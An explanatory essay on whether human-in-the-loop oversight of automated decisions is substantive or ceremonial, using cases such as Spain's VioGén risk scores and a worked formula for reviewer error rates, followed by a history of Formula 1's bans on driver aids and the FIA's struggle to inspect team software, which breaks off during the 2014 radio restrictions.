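# When a required human in the loop has only a ceremonial role

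## What human-in-the-loop rules ask for, and how to tell whether the human matters

A human in the loop is a person who has to act before a machine's output takes effect, such as the official who signs a benefit decision that software has drafted. Laws and company policies in many fields require one, mostly in the hope that the person will stop the machine's mistakes. In a looser arrangement, called human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

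Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate how likely a domestic violence victim is to be abused again. An officer asks the victim questions and enters her answers, and the program returns a score from no risk to extreme risk, which determines her protection. As the humans in the loop, officers may overrule the score and are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. They accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. A judicial review examined the killings of 98 women whom the program had assessed, 55 of them at negligible or low risk. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the system, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

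The 95 percent agreement rate doesn't prove that officers accepted the scores without scrutiny, although Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, concludes that the police had left the decision to an algorithm. If 95 percent of the scores were right and officers corrected the rest, the agreement rate would be the same. The killings show that some low scores were terribly wrong, but not how often officers corrected a wrong score. The figure is often repeated, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, and later reports may only be passing it on.

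Oversight is ceremonial if the required person is present but outcomes would be nearly the same without them. It is substantive if the person can and does improve outcomes when the machine is wrong.

### Gates and switches

The difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop is what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human in the loop to a gate, because no decision comes out until the person acts. The human on the loop is more like a switch, because the process runs to its end unless someone diverts it. A program that waits for its operator's approval may look almost the same on screen as one that proceeds unless the operator objects within a few seconds, but if the operator isn't paying attention, only the second will proceed.

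One person can be in the loop and on the loop at the same time. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but reroutes around traffic on its own. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. For emergency braking, the driver is neither in nor on the loop, because the car brakes faster than anyone could intervene.

Baum and Laux argue that a gate is often not the stronger safeguard, because a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. A well-prepared watcher with a working switch may protect people better. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the watcher's role, whereas regulators commonly use it for both roles. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the loop metaphor for decision systems altogether.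 It compares the metaphor's use to greenwashing, because the phrase "human in the loop" reassures the public without specifying what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect.

### Why require a person at all

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely state what they want the human to do. They count nine possible roles, including slowing a process down and preserving somebody's job. For most purposes, the reasons for requiring a person fall into three groups.

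Sometimes a rule requires a human because human performance is the point of the activity. People watch a motor race to find out who drives best, which is why Formula 1 requires its drivers to drive "alone and unaided". Software that braked later and more precisely than any driver would make the cars faster but defeat the purpose of the contest. Such a rule can be justified without evidence that humans do the job better than machines, and it may be most necessary when they do it worse.

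Far more often, regulators want a human to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system, MIDAS, that accused benefit claimants of fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many claimants never checked, and if no answer came, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of the fully automatic accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. The audit also suggests that a process can include a human and still make many errors. After a class action, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

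The remaining reason is that somebody should answer for the decision. A person can give reasons, listen to an objection and take the blame, and many people feel that a serious decision about them should come from someone who can. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI had contributed to them.

A rule can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An official who signs a refusal gives the applicant someone to appeal to, even if that official has never corrected the software. An anonymous checker may correct the software daily but be of no use to an applicant who wants a hearing. In a race, a system that quietly corrected the driver's mistakes would reduce errors but defeat the purpose of requiring a human to drive. Confusion arises when lawmakers have one purpose in mind and the organisation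 serves another, for instance when lawmakers promise protection against faulty software and the agency only has an official sign the decisions. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are "stand-ins", there to show that somebody has done something about automation. The researcher Ben Green, whose criticism Wilson and colleagues take up, sees a worse effect, which is that a nominal human overseer can make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid blame for the harm.

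### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the aim of reducing risk. It holds that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. This list helps in judging whether a person in a real arrangement could catch errors, because someone can meet several of these conditions and still be ineffective for lack of one.

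Causal power means that the person's action makes a difference to the result. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing where the lights run on a fixed timer has none. Sterz and colleagues call such options pseudo-options and give the example of a broken stop button. Rules can also take away causal power. Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reported that the rules made it difficult to change a profile once the system had assigned it. A clerk who saw that a profile was wrong could therefore do little about it.

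Epistemic access means knowing enough to tell when to act and what to do. Someone asked to sign a contract in a language they cannot read is free to refuse but cannot tell whether they should. The knowledge can be imperfect, but it has to cover what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Sometimes this takes a specialist. For example, an experienced physician can spot a false diagnosis that a novice would accept.

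Self-control means that the person can decide what to do and carry it through. A driver fighting sleep on an empty motorway lacks it, even with a steering wheel and a clear view of the road. A healthy, rested person might also lack it if their job is to watch a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which nothing ever happens. Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective if a normal person's mind would wander, which puts the fault in the design of the job.

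Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A shop assistant who must check customers' ages but earns commission on every bottle has a reason not to check carefully. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of people of colour. Milder conflicts are probably more common. A recruiter responsible both for fairness and for inviting the strongest candidates may find that the two duties conflict. And if reviewers must file a report explaining every override, some will stop overriding.

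According to Sterz and colleagues, three of the four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are exactly what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome. An employer who withholds any of them cannot fairly blame the overseer for the outcome.

The definitions are loose by design. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and effectiveness comes in degrees, so the list is better at finding where an arrangement will fail than at measuring how well it works. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that overseers can introduce their own mistakes and biases. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence.

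A small exercise shows how quickly ordinary working conditions weaken the four. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's marking of student tests. Each participant had twenty minutes to check 82 answers, a little under fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They knew the subject and had the model solution, but they didn't have time to use either.

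### Automation bias, lost skill and misplaced blame

Even a well-placed reviewer tends to drift towards agreeing with the machine. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. When a system is nearly always right, checking it rarely turns up anything, so a sensible person with other work to do will check less. Months without a bad result then produce what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". This tendency grows with the system's reliability, so the reviewer is least alert when an error finally comes.

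It also matters when reviewers see the machine's answer. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the file will tend to notice whatever fits the score. Sterz and colleagues mention a possible remedy, showing reviewers the machine's answer only after they have reached their own, but this loses some of the time the machine was supposed to save. Some reviewers have the opposite problem, trusting themselves too much and overturning correct outputs.

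Loss of skill happens more slowly. People get worse at a task when they stop doing it, and automation removes the routine cases that maintain the skill while leaving the human the rare and difficult ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) recounts what may be its best-known instance. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the crew to fly. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where a pilot spends more time monitoring than steering.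 Lost skill was not the only cause. The cockpit gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing with the controls, and stall warnings sounded when they made the right correction. Elish also says that automation has made flying much safer overall.

News reports of the crash concentrated on the pilots. Few said much about the fact that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish calls this pattern the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

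At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full and misled them. Headlines blamed human error. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver may well have been looking at her phone, but Elish argues that the job itself, hours of watching followed by a demand for instant action, was one that people are known to do badly.

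The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the operators could not see the malfunction, and that the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. Operators seem most likely to become the crumple zone when an accident is sudden and public and they were at the controls.

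This complicates the argument for requiring a human so that someone is accountable. If the person had real power, information and time, holding them accountable is fair and may make them more careful. Otherwise, the requirement provides someone to blame without fixing the cause of the accident.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a reviewer does have some power and some skill. Whether the reviewer improves results then depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the machine's error rate. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. And let *f* be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The errors left at the end are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer created:

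final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a machine is wrong 2 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40 percent of its errors but makes 1 percent of its correct outputs wrong. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 80 of them, leaving 120, and introduces 98 new errors among the 9,800 correct outputs. The total is 218 errors, or 2.18 percent, compared with 200, or 2 percent, without the reviewer.

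More than half of this reviewer's changes were for the worse, yet the reviewer looks diligent from outside because the override rate is close to the machine's true error rate. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, here 178 in 10,000, or 1.78 percent.

Correct outputs vastly outnumber wrong ones, so a reviewer who wrongly overrides even a small share of them can add more errors than they remove. The reviewer helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate and *f* is the false override rate. If the machine errs 2 percent of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 49 times the false override rate. If it errs only 0.5 percent of the time, a reviewer who spoils 1 percent of correct outputs does harm even after catching every error. This is consistent with an analysis of more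 than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and co-workers, reported by Wilson and colleagues, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose performance where the AI was stronger than the human and to gain where it was not.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, though often they aren't. Police lose some time when an officer needlessly raises a woman's risk score, but she may die if the officer leaves a false low score in place. If a missed error counts ten times as much as a false override, the reviewer above is well worth having, because review cuts total harm from 2,000 units to 1,298. But as Crootof and colleagues point out, catching more errors usually means raising more false alarms. An employer who simply tells reviewers to override more often will therefore tend to increase both *c* and *f*.

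We can't tell from the override rate which of these is happening. The machine makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, and each reviewer below changes 178 outputs.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 170 | 8 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| The reviewer in the example | 80 | 98 | 1.78% | 2.18% |
| Picks cases at random | 4 | 174 | 1.78% | 3.70% |

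An override rate of zero means the reviewer corrected none of the machine's errors. Any other rate, including the 5 percent in Spain, could come from excellent work or from guessing. A reviewer's name on the form is even weaker evidence that oversight works. To test whether it works, somebody has to know the right answers in a sample of cases, including those the reviewer approved. They can then count how many of the machine's errors the reviewer caught and how many new ones the reviewer made.

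## Formula 1's driver aids: banned in 1994, allowed in 2001, banned again in 2008

Formula 1's rules require drivers to drive "alone and unaided". To enforce this, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which writes and polices the rules, has to know which parts of the driving the car does by itself. That became hard in the early 1990s, when teams moved some of the driver's work into software. The FIA banned most of these systems, called driver aids, from 1994, legalised several in 2001 because it couldn't tell who was cheating, and completed a new ban in 2008.

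### What the aids did

The Williams FW15C, in which Alain Prost won the 1993 championship, had nearly all of these driver aids. Hughes and Piola, in *TECH TUESDAY*, describe its active suspension, in which a computer responded to the loads on the car by lengthening or shortening a hydraulic actuator at each wheel. An ordinary car dives when it brakes and rolls when it corners, which disturbs the airflow that presses it onto the road. The active suspension held the car at the height and angle where the airflow worked best. On the previous year's car the driver could adjust that angle with a knob, but on the FW15C software adjusted it. The magazine Motor Sport reported that when Prost's teammate, Damon Hill, tested a version with ordinary springs in August 1993, it was about 1.5 seconds slower.

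In the gearbox's semi-automatic mode, the car changed gear when the driver pulled a paddle behind the steering wheel. In its automatic mode, the car also chose when to change, until the driver touched a paddle. Anti-lock brakes, which Williams raced from the 1993 French Grand Prix, controlled each wheel separately. In Howard's *Grand designs 1994*, the team's technical director, Patrick Head, recalls that drivers could press the pedal as hard as they liked without locking a wheel, and could brake much deeper into a corner. At the start of the race, launch control worked the clutch, gears and engine after a single action by the driver.

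Traction control prevented wheelspin. When a driver presses the accelerator too hard out of a corner, the rear wheels turn faster than the car is moving and the tyres slide. Engineers measure this as slip:

slip = (wheel speed − car speed) / car speed

Wheel speed here is the speed of the tyre's surface as it turns. If that is 33 metres per second and the car is doing 30, the slip is 3/30, or 10 percent. Sensors on the four wheels can supply both numbers, because the front wheels, which the engine doesn't drive, roll at roughly the speed of the car. If the slip is above a target, the computer cuts the engine's torque, then keeps measuring and adjusting until the slip falls to the target. With a target of 5 percent and the car still at 30 metres per second, the wheel speed has to fall to 31.5. The target is above zero because a tyre has to slip a little to push the car forward. The computer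 can cut torque through the throttle or the fuel, or by interrupting the ignition, a method that Honda's *RA808E* describes.

The engineer Peter Wright (2001), in *All change!*, adds that traction control does this "independent of the driver's throttle demand". The driver requests power with the accelerator pedal, and the computer supplies as much as the tyres can use. Hill called the system "obviously a big help, especially in the wet" in Motor Sport's *Traction control and ABS* (June 1993). Nigel Mansell, the 1992 champion, never liked it. When Williams perfected its version, he accused the team of trying to cancel out his advantage over his teammate at the start.

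Head didn't think active suspension was a driver aid, because it did nothing the driver would otherwise have done. He was right about most of what the system did, since no driver could have adjusted the suspension at all four wheels through a corner. Throttle control on a wet track, by contrast, had long separated the best drivers from the others.

### The decision of 1993

In February 1993 Max Mosley, president of the FIA's sporting arm, FISA, announced a plan to ban sophisticated driver aids from 1994. The stated purpose of the whole package was to reduce costs for the smaller teams, according to The Independent's *Motor Racing* (1993). Head replied that he would give up traction control, which did "take away from the skill of the driver". He said active suspension and semi-automatic gearboxes did not. Most teams were already acquiring them, and a ban would waste the money. Peter Collins,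 who ran Lotus, said his car's active suspension had cost only about £130,000.

The other common argument was that the aids reduced the driver's role. Motor Sport's March 1993 editorial, *Common-sense cuts*, welcomed the end of costly electronics that had "diminished the racing driver's art", and added that a car sliding through a bend looks faster than one cornering as if on rails. Safety was also an argument for the ban. RaceFans, a motor racing website, reports that rising cornering speeds worried the FIA, and Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026) lists safety first in its explanation.

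Safety was probably not the main reason for the ban, because Mosley could have avoided a legal problem by making a safety case. The Concorde Agreement, the contract between the FIA and the teams, required everyone's consent to such changes and at least a full season's notice, with an exception for safety. According to *The 1993 Technical Rule changes*, a historical note on Grand Prix engines, the exception didn't cover Mosley's proposals. He reportedly admitted that they might be a legal breach of the agreement but not a "moral" one.

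Williams and McLaren, which had invested most in the technology, resisted. FISA then used the existing rules to put pressure on them. At the Canadian Grand Prix in June, its technical delegate declared that active suspension and traction control were already illegal, which made every car on the grid illegal except the Lolas. FISA's world council upheld this on 15 July and added anti-lock brakes to the list, but Allsop (1993) reported in *Motor Racing* that the council would permit semi-automatic gearboxes. According to the historical note, the delegate had missed the supposed breach for 22 races. Motor Sport's *Shades of grey* compared the ruling to changing the number of balls in an over halfway through a cricket Test match. It pointed out that rival teams had copied the technology and never protested against it.

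A week later, at a five-hour meeting near the Hockenheim circuit on 22 July, the teams gave in and accepted radical changes for 1994 in return for keeping their systems until the end of the season, Allsop reported. FISA confirmed the ban on 3 August. The semi-automatic gearbox stayed legal, so drivers no longer had to work a clutch and lever to change gear, but they still had to decide when to change.

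### The Benetton investigation

In *Delirium Tremens*, Mosley told Motor Sport before the 1994 season that each team would have to show that its car had no traction control. Deliberate cheats would face "Draconian" penalties, meaning exclusion from the championship. He also wanted to get rid of electronic throttles, partly because inspectors couldn't check their hardware and software in a reasonable time.

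The test came at the third race, the San Marino Grand Prix at Imola on 1 May, which Michael Schumacher won for Benetton. According to Howard, Ayrton Senna, who crashed fatally in the race, had been convinced that Benetton was still using the banned electronics. That day the FIA asked the teams of the first three cars for their source code, the form of a program that people can read. It had hired LDRA, a Liverpool company that checked aircraft software, to analyse the code.

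One team complied in full. Benetton answered on 10 May that it couldn't release the code for commercial reasons, and offered a demonstration instead. It cancelled the tests due on 28 June and held them on 6 July, but LDRA still had questions it could answer only by reading the code. Its analysts read the code at Benetton's factory on 19 July, more than eleven weeks after the race. The FIA (1994) published the resulting report by its technical delegate, Charlie Whiting.

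The software from Imola contained launch control. Benetton said that it used the system only in testing, and that switching it on required recompiling the code (translating the source code into machine instructions again). LDRA found that the claim about recompiling was untrue, because anyone with a laptop could enable launch control in seconds. The laptop's menu displayed ten options. Launch control was option 13, which did not appear on the screen, but an operator could select it by scrolling past the tenth option. The driver then had to move the gear paddles in a particular sequence, with a specific gear selected and the clutch and throttle pedals in certain positions. The car could then make a fully automatic start, including traction control.

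Benetton's representatives said the laptop route surprised them and the elaborate procedure was there to prevent accidents. Motor Sport's *Benetton in the dock* reported that the team also said it had developed the system in case the 1994 rules allowed it. People in the pit lane derided much of this, though some pointed out that other teams also had leftover code in their cars and that removing it took time. Benetton also argued that deleting the routines would have made the rest of its software unstable. Head later said his own engineers had removed everything they weren't using.

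The investigators could show that the car carried a banned system, that the menu hid it and that someone could have enabled it very quickly, but not that anyone had done so on the grid at Imola. Recorded data from the car would not have settled this either. LDRA's Mike Hennell told reporters that any telemetry, the stream of measurements a car sends to its team, "could be a simulation" and might not even have come from a car.

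Whiting concluded that he was "not satisfied" that Schumacher's car had complied with the rules throughout the event. Since the burden of proof lay with the team, that might have been enough to condemn it, but the World Motor Sport Council, the FIA's ruling body for racing, wanted evidence of use before it would take away a result. In the FIA's ruling of 26 July 1994, the council found that Benetton's computer, "in common with the other two teams", contained a facility capable of breaking the rules. It found no evidence that the facility had been used and some evidence that it had not, so Schumacher kept the win. The council fined Benetton and McLaren $100,000 each for failing to hand over their source code promptly. In September it also let McLaren off for an illegal automatic gear change at the same race, as Allsop (1994) reported in *Motor Racing*.

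On 27 July Whiting sent the teams new requirements, which the FIA (1994) also published. Teams had to declare any feature that might break the rules, even a disabled one, and remove it after the Belgian Grand Prix. From the Italian Grand Prix in September, the FIA would assume that a forbidden system was there to be used, so it would not have to prove use. Teams also had to supply the compilers that turned source code into machine code, and give each program a version number that matched its source, because otherwise an inspector might read one program while the car ran another.

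In *Interview with Max Mosley* (September 1994), Mosley conceded that after Imola the FIA should arguably have refused to let cars out of the pit lane until it had their code. He said a team with a program too secret to show should leave it at home.

### What a software inspector can miss

Over the next seven years the FIA's inspectors and the teams' engineers spent thousands of hours going through control code line by line, according to Wright, and the accusations continued. One reason was that it was unclear what counted as traction control. A program can limit wheelspin without calculating slip. In a given gear, engine speed and wheel speed rise together, so if the engine gains speed faster than the car does, the wheels are probably spinning. A program that stops the engine from accelerating too quickly in low gears can therefore do much of what traction control does, using sensors that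 are legal for other purposes. Its designers can say, with some justification, that it only makes the engine easier to drive.

The FIA had met this problem early in 1994, when Ferrari arrived at practice for a race at Aida in Japan with a device that reduced power in the lower gears. Mosley said it clearly wasn't traction control but was still a driver aid, and he thought Ferrari would have had a good case before the stewards. Teams could also repurpose permitted functions. In 2000, Taylor reported in *Modern Times* a move to ban pit-lane speed limiters because at least one team was thought to have adapted its limiter to control wheelspin.

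Another problem was that inspectors could learn what a program did only if the team showed them the real one. In 1994 Hennell had doubted that teams could write code that destroyed parts of itself before an investigation, and he thought such code would be dangerous in a car travelling at 200 miles an hour. But by 2000, according to Wright, the FIA had evidence of techniques for masking the true function of code or destroying it after use.

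The banned function might also be outside the inspected computer. Head says that in 2001 a team he doesn't name shaped an electronics board to look like part of the car's wiring. The board altered the signal from the accelerator pedal, so the FIA could record exactly what the driver had asked for while the engine received a different instruction.

Older tricks had been easier to police. "You can't see software", as Taylor put it, but everyone could see the large fan that sucked Brabham's car onto the track when it raced in 1978, and the authorities changed the rules to exclude it.

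### Why the FIA gave way in 2001

Mosley said in 2000 that one team had probably used illegal traction control the year before, and the FIA admitted that it could not police the ban effectively, Autosport's *Mosley* reported. The FIA first tried to make cheating harder by restricting how teams could control their engines, but this also disrupted the engines' normal running. Mario Illien, who designed engines for McLaren, said the result was like fuelling them through "an extremely expensive carburetor".

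At the end of that year the teams' technical directors proposed to lift restrictions on electronic control of engines and gearboxes, and to tighten the ban on it in the brakes, steering and suspension. According to *Traction control returns; but it's not quite as simple as that* (2000), Mosley believed that Formula 1 should be a drivers' championship but had some sympathy for the teams' wish to develop electronics with a link to road cars. Ferrari and three teams with ties to it then voted against an immediate change. The compromise was to start the change at the Spanish Grand Prix in April 2001, the fifth race of the season.

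The FIA announced the final decision on 23 February. Atlas F1's *Traction Control Clears Final Hurdle* (2001), a Reuters report, quotes Mosley telling an Italian newspaper that it was "impossible to be certain that teams were respecting the rules". He added that he still opposed traction control and that one or two teams had broken the rules in some races in 2000.

Under the new rules, gearboxes could shift up and down automatically. At the start, the driver only had to command the car to leave, and the computer worked the throttle and clutch. The FIA forbade any system that detected the start lights and launched the car by itself, so the driver's reaction time still mattered. The driver remained a human in the loop during the start but contributed little beyond that reaction. Wright expected near-perfect starts across the grid and a smaller advantage for the best drivers in the rain.

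The FIA's brake rule differed in banning all powered devices from the brakes, rather than banning anti-lock braking as a function. An inspector could check for those devices by looking for an actuator with wires or hoses running to it, regardless of what the software did.

Mosley later disputed that the old ban had been unenforceable. In Autosport's *F1 shake-up*, from January 2003, he argued that the teams' systems hadn't worked when they became legal, so the teams could not have been running them during the ban. The order of the grid had indeed changed little. But his argument is hard to reconcile with his own statements in 2000 and 2001. A team might also hide a crude system for years and still struggle to build a full one. And it doesn't help a regulator to learn after legalisation that most teams had probably been obeying the rules.

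### Launch control and telemetry, 2002 to 2004

By 2002 teams also had two-way telemetry, which sent a car's measurements to the pits and let engineers change its settings remotely. On 15 January 2003 the FIA announced that it would end this, along with traction control, launch control and fully automatic gearboxes. Two teams had disappeared within a year, and *The FIA's press statement* (2003) was mostly about money. The FIA couldn't change the technical rules for 2003 without every team's consent, so it proposed to enforce Article 61, the existing "alone and unaided" rule, more strictly.

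At the teams' own suggestion, the rules for 2003 required each team to be able to show compliance without a software inspection. The FIA intended to rely on physical inspection alone by 2004. It believed this would require standard electronic control units, the computers that run a car's engine and transmission, unless the teams found an equally good method. An inspector can't tell by looking at a team's own unit whether it contains traction control, but can see whether the car has the approved unit.

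The FIA soon scaled back its plan. Williams and McLaren went to arbitration, and the FIA delayed the ban until 2004, partly because it didn't want to buy expensive policing equipment and then lose the case, according to Autosport's *FIA delays driver aids ban until 2004*. After a meeting on 29 April 2003, the FIA and the teams agreed to ban launch control and automatic gearboxes in 2004 but keep traction control. Teams could receive data from the car but not send any to it. Autosport's *The Full FIA Announcement on the 2004 Rules* gives cost as the reason for keeping traction control. The engine makers had also told the FIA that a ban would be "almost impossible to police" and that competition would force them to build costly mechanical substitutes, according to Autosport's *FIA trades traction control for 'one-engine' rule*. In exchange for keeping traction control, they promised smaller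 teams affordable engines.

From 2004 to 2007, drivers had to make the start and choose the gears themselves, but software could still limit wheelspin out of every corner.

### One control unit for every car

AI Online's *New electronic solutions to provide cost-effective power train control* (2006) reported that a partnership of McLaren Electronic Systems and Microsoft had won the FIA's tender to supply a standard unit from 2008 to 2010. From the first race of 2008, every car carried this unit, built to the FIA's specification. It controlled the engine, gearbox and clutch and collected data from more than 100 sensors. According to Rediff's *Main rule changes for 2008 F1 season* (2008), the unit allowed the FIA to ban traction control again. Renault estimated that cars would be up to 0.4 seconds a lap slower without the aids.

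Before 2008, inspectors had to work out what each team's own program could do, and the people who wrote it had every reason to confuse them. From 2008, all the teams used standard code to manage the engine, gearbox, clutch and differential, and could adjust only a few parameters, according to *The Watchmen*, an article on the FIA's technical staff. The inspectors instead had to check that the car ran the approved program and that nothing else interfered with it.

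The data helped with the second task. In Autosport's *TC ban 'won't improve racing'*, the engineer Mike Gascoyne said that the FIA now had access to all the data from the car, which made cheating much more difficult. "But never say never", he added. A board disguised as wiring would still have been outside the standard unit, but its effects might have shown up in the data.

The teams had to trust the supplier instead of one another, and the supplier was a sister company of a competitor, McLaren. Jean Todt, who ran Ferrari, said he would have preferred another company and that the situation needed watching, according to Pitpass' *New ECU favours McLaren, says Todt* (2008). He accepted the choice because McLaren and Microsoft had made the cheapest offer.

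### Better wording or better inspection

The modern rule, as quoted in its 2021 wording by RacingNews365's *The slippery history of traction control in F1*, forbids any device "capable of preventing the driven wheels from spinning under power". It even forbids devices that warn the driver of wheelspin. The wording is strong because the FIA needs to show only what a system could do, not that anyone used it.

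But the FIA had adopted much the same principle in July 1994, when it announced that it would assume a team meant to use any forbidden program in its car. If Mosley was right about 1999 and 2000, teams cheated anyway. The larger change between the failed 1994 ban and the lasting 2008 ban was in what inspectors could find out. The wording of a rule helped most when it gave inspectors something visible to look for, as with the powered brakes.

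The comparison is imperfect. The FIA banned launch control and automatic gearboxes in 2004, four years before the standard computer arrived, so that computer can't have been necessary for banning every aid. Those two may be easier to police, since the data should reveal a gear change made without a pull on the paddle. The lack of convictions after 2008 doesn't prove that everyone obeyed. In 2013 rivals suspected Red Bull's championship-winning car of using some form of traction control, though nobody proved it. The common code was also easiest to maintain while the engines were simple. The hybrid power units of 2014 forced the FIA to rethink the standard computer, and by 2026 software that controls when the car has power had again raised the question of the driver's role.

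### Money and the driver's role

A more cynical reading is that concern for the driver's role was largely a pretext for the bans. Mosley presented the 1993 measures as a way to cut costs. An essay in the London Review of Books the following year pointed to falling television audiences and to the determination of Bernie Ecclestone, the sport's commercial chief, to stop the loss of income. Head believed that Ferrari had played a major part in getting active suspension banned because the team wasn't good at building it. In its tender for the standard unit, the FIA also promised lower costs and closer competition.

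Active suspension is the best evidence for this reading, because banning it gave the driver hardly any work back. The 2003 settlement is nearly as good, because the FIA could have removed traction control but kept it when the teams showed that removal would be expensive.

Money doesn't explain everything. By 2000 it would have been easiest to legalise traction control and stop paying for inspections, but Mosley still resisted. Taylor reported that Mosley saw steering, braking and using the throttle as the three basic skills needed to drive a car quickly round a track, and argued that traction control would remove one of them. Even Head, whose team stood to lose the most in 1993, agreed that it took away from the driver's skill.

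The two motives are also hard to separate because the sport makes its money from people who want to watch drivers. The car makers, which had gained influence over the rules since 1994, defended traction control as relevant to road cars and opposed a standard unit. In a 2006 FIA survey, 64 percent of fans wanted more emphasis on driver skill over electronic aids, according to RaceFans, whose guide to the standard unit says Mosley used the survey to get the teams to agree to the unit.

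## Formula 1's limits on team radio, 2014 to 2016

By 2014 the standard control unit had made it hard to hide traction control in a car, but drivers were getting help from their engineers by radio. Sensors sent measurements to the pits, where engineers compared each driver with his teammate corner by corner and told him what to change. The FIA began to restrict this advice in September 2014. By March 2016 it allowed teams to send their drivers only 24 kinds of message. It dropped almost all the limits four months later, after drivers in several races struggled with faults that their engineers could not freely discuss with them.

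The FIA based the limits on one sentence, Article 27.1 of its *2016 F1 Sporting Regulations* (2016), which said "The driver must drive the car alone and unaided". *Ambiguity* (2003) dates the rule to October 1993, the month the FIA's council ratified the first ban on driver aids. The rule doesn't mention radios, and the FIA didn't add anything about them. In the FIA's *2014 Singapore Grand Prix Charlie Whiting Briefing* (2014), race director Charlie Whiting told reporters that the rule was originally meant to cover things like traction control and to guard against aids that nobody had thought of yet. He now read it more strictly, and sent the teams his reading in technical directives, which clarify the rules without changing them.

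The FIA had tried this before, in January 2003, when its cost-cutting package banned all radio between driver and pits under the same "alone and unaided" rule, according to *The FIA's press statement*. Michael Schumacher and BMW's motorsport director, Gerhard Berger, argued that drivers needed the radio to hear about hazards ahead, The Irish Times reported. The FIA relented a week later, on condition that it and the broadcasters could listen in, according to Autosport's *Technical Working Group Approves Radical Changes*.

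### From forbidden advice to a list of permitted messages

Whiting's first notice in 2014 prohibited any information "related to the performance of the car or driver", according to *FIA to limit radio transmissions on car performance* (2014). The detailed list that followed, in *FIA clarifies radio transmission restrictions* (2014), barred engineers from discussing engine settings or how much fuel to save. From the next race, it also barred them from discussing tyre temperatures and brake wear. Engineers couldn't tell a driver whether he was using the right torque map, the setting that links the accelerator pedal to the engine's output, even if he asked.

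Within days the FIA narrowed the ban. Teams had chosen between two types of dashboard a year earlier, and one displayed much more than the other, so a sudden full ban would have hurt some teams far more than others. For the rest of 2014 the FIA prohibited only coaching. *FIA revises radio ban to driver performance only* (2014) lists driving lines, braking points, gear choice and throttle use among the banned subjects. Whiting gave the example of brake balance, the split of braking between front and rear wheels. An engineer could tell the driver to change it for the whole lap, but not to move it one click forward for turn five and two clicks back for turn ten. He said restrictions on technical messages would follow the next season.

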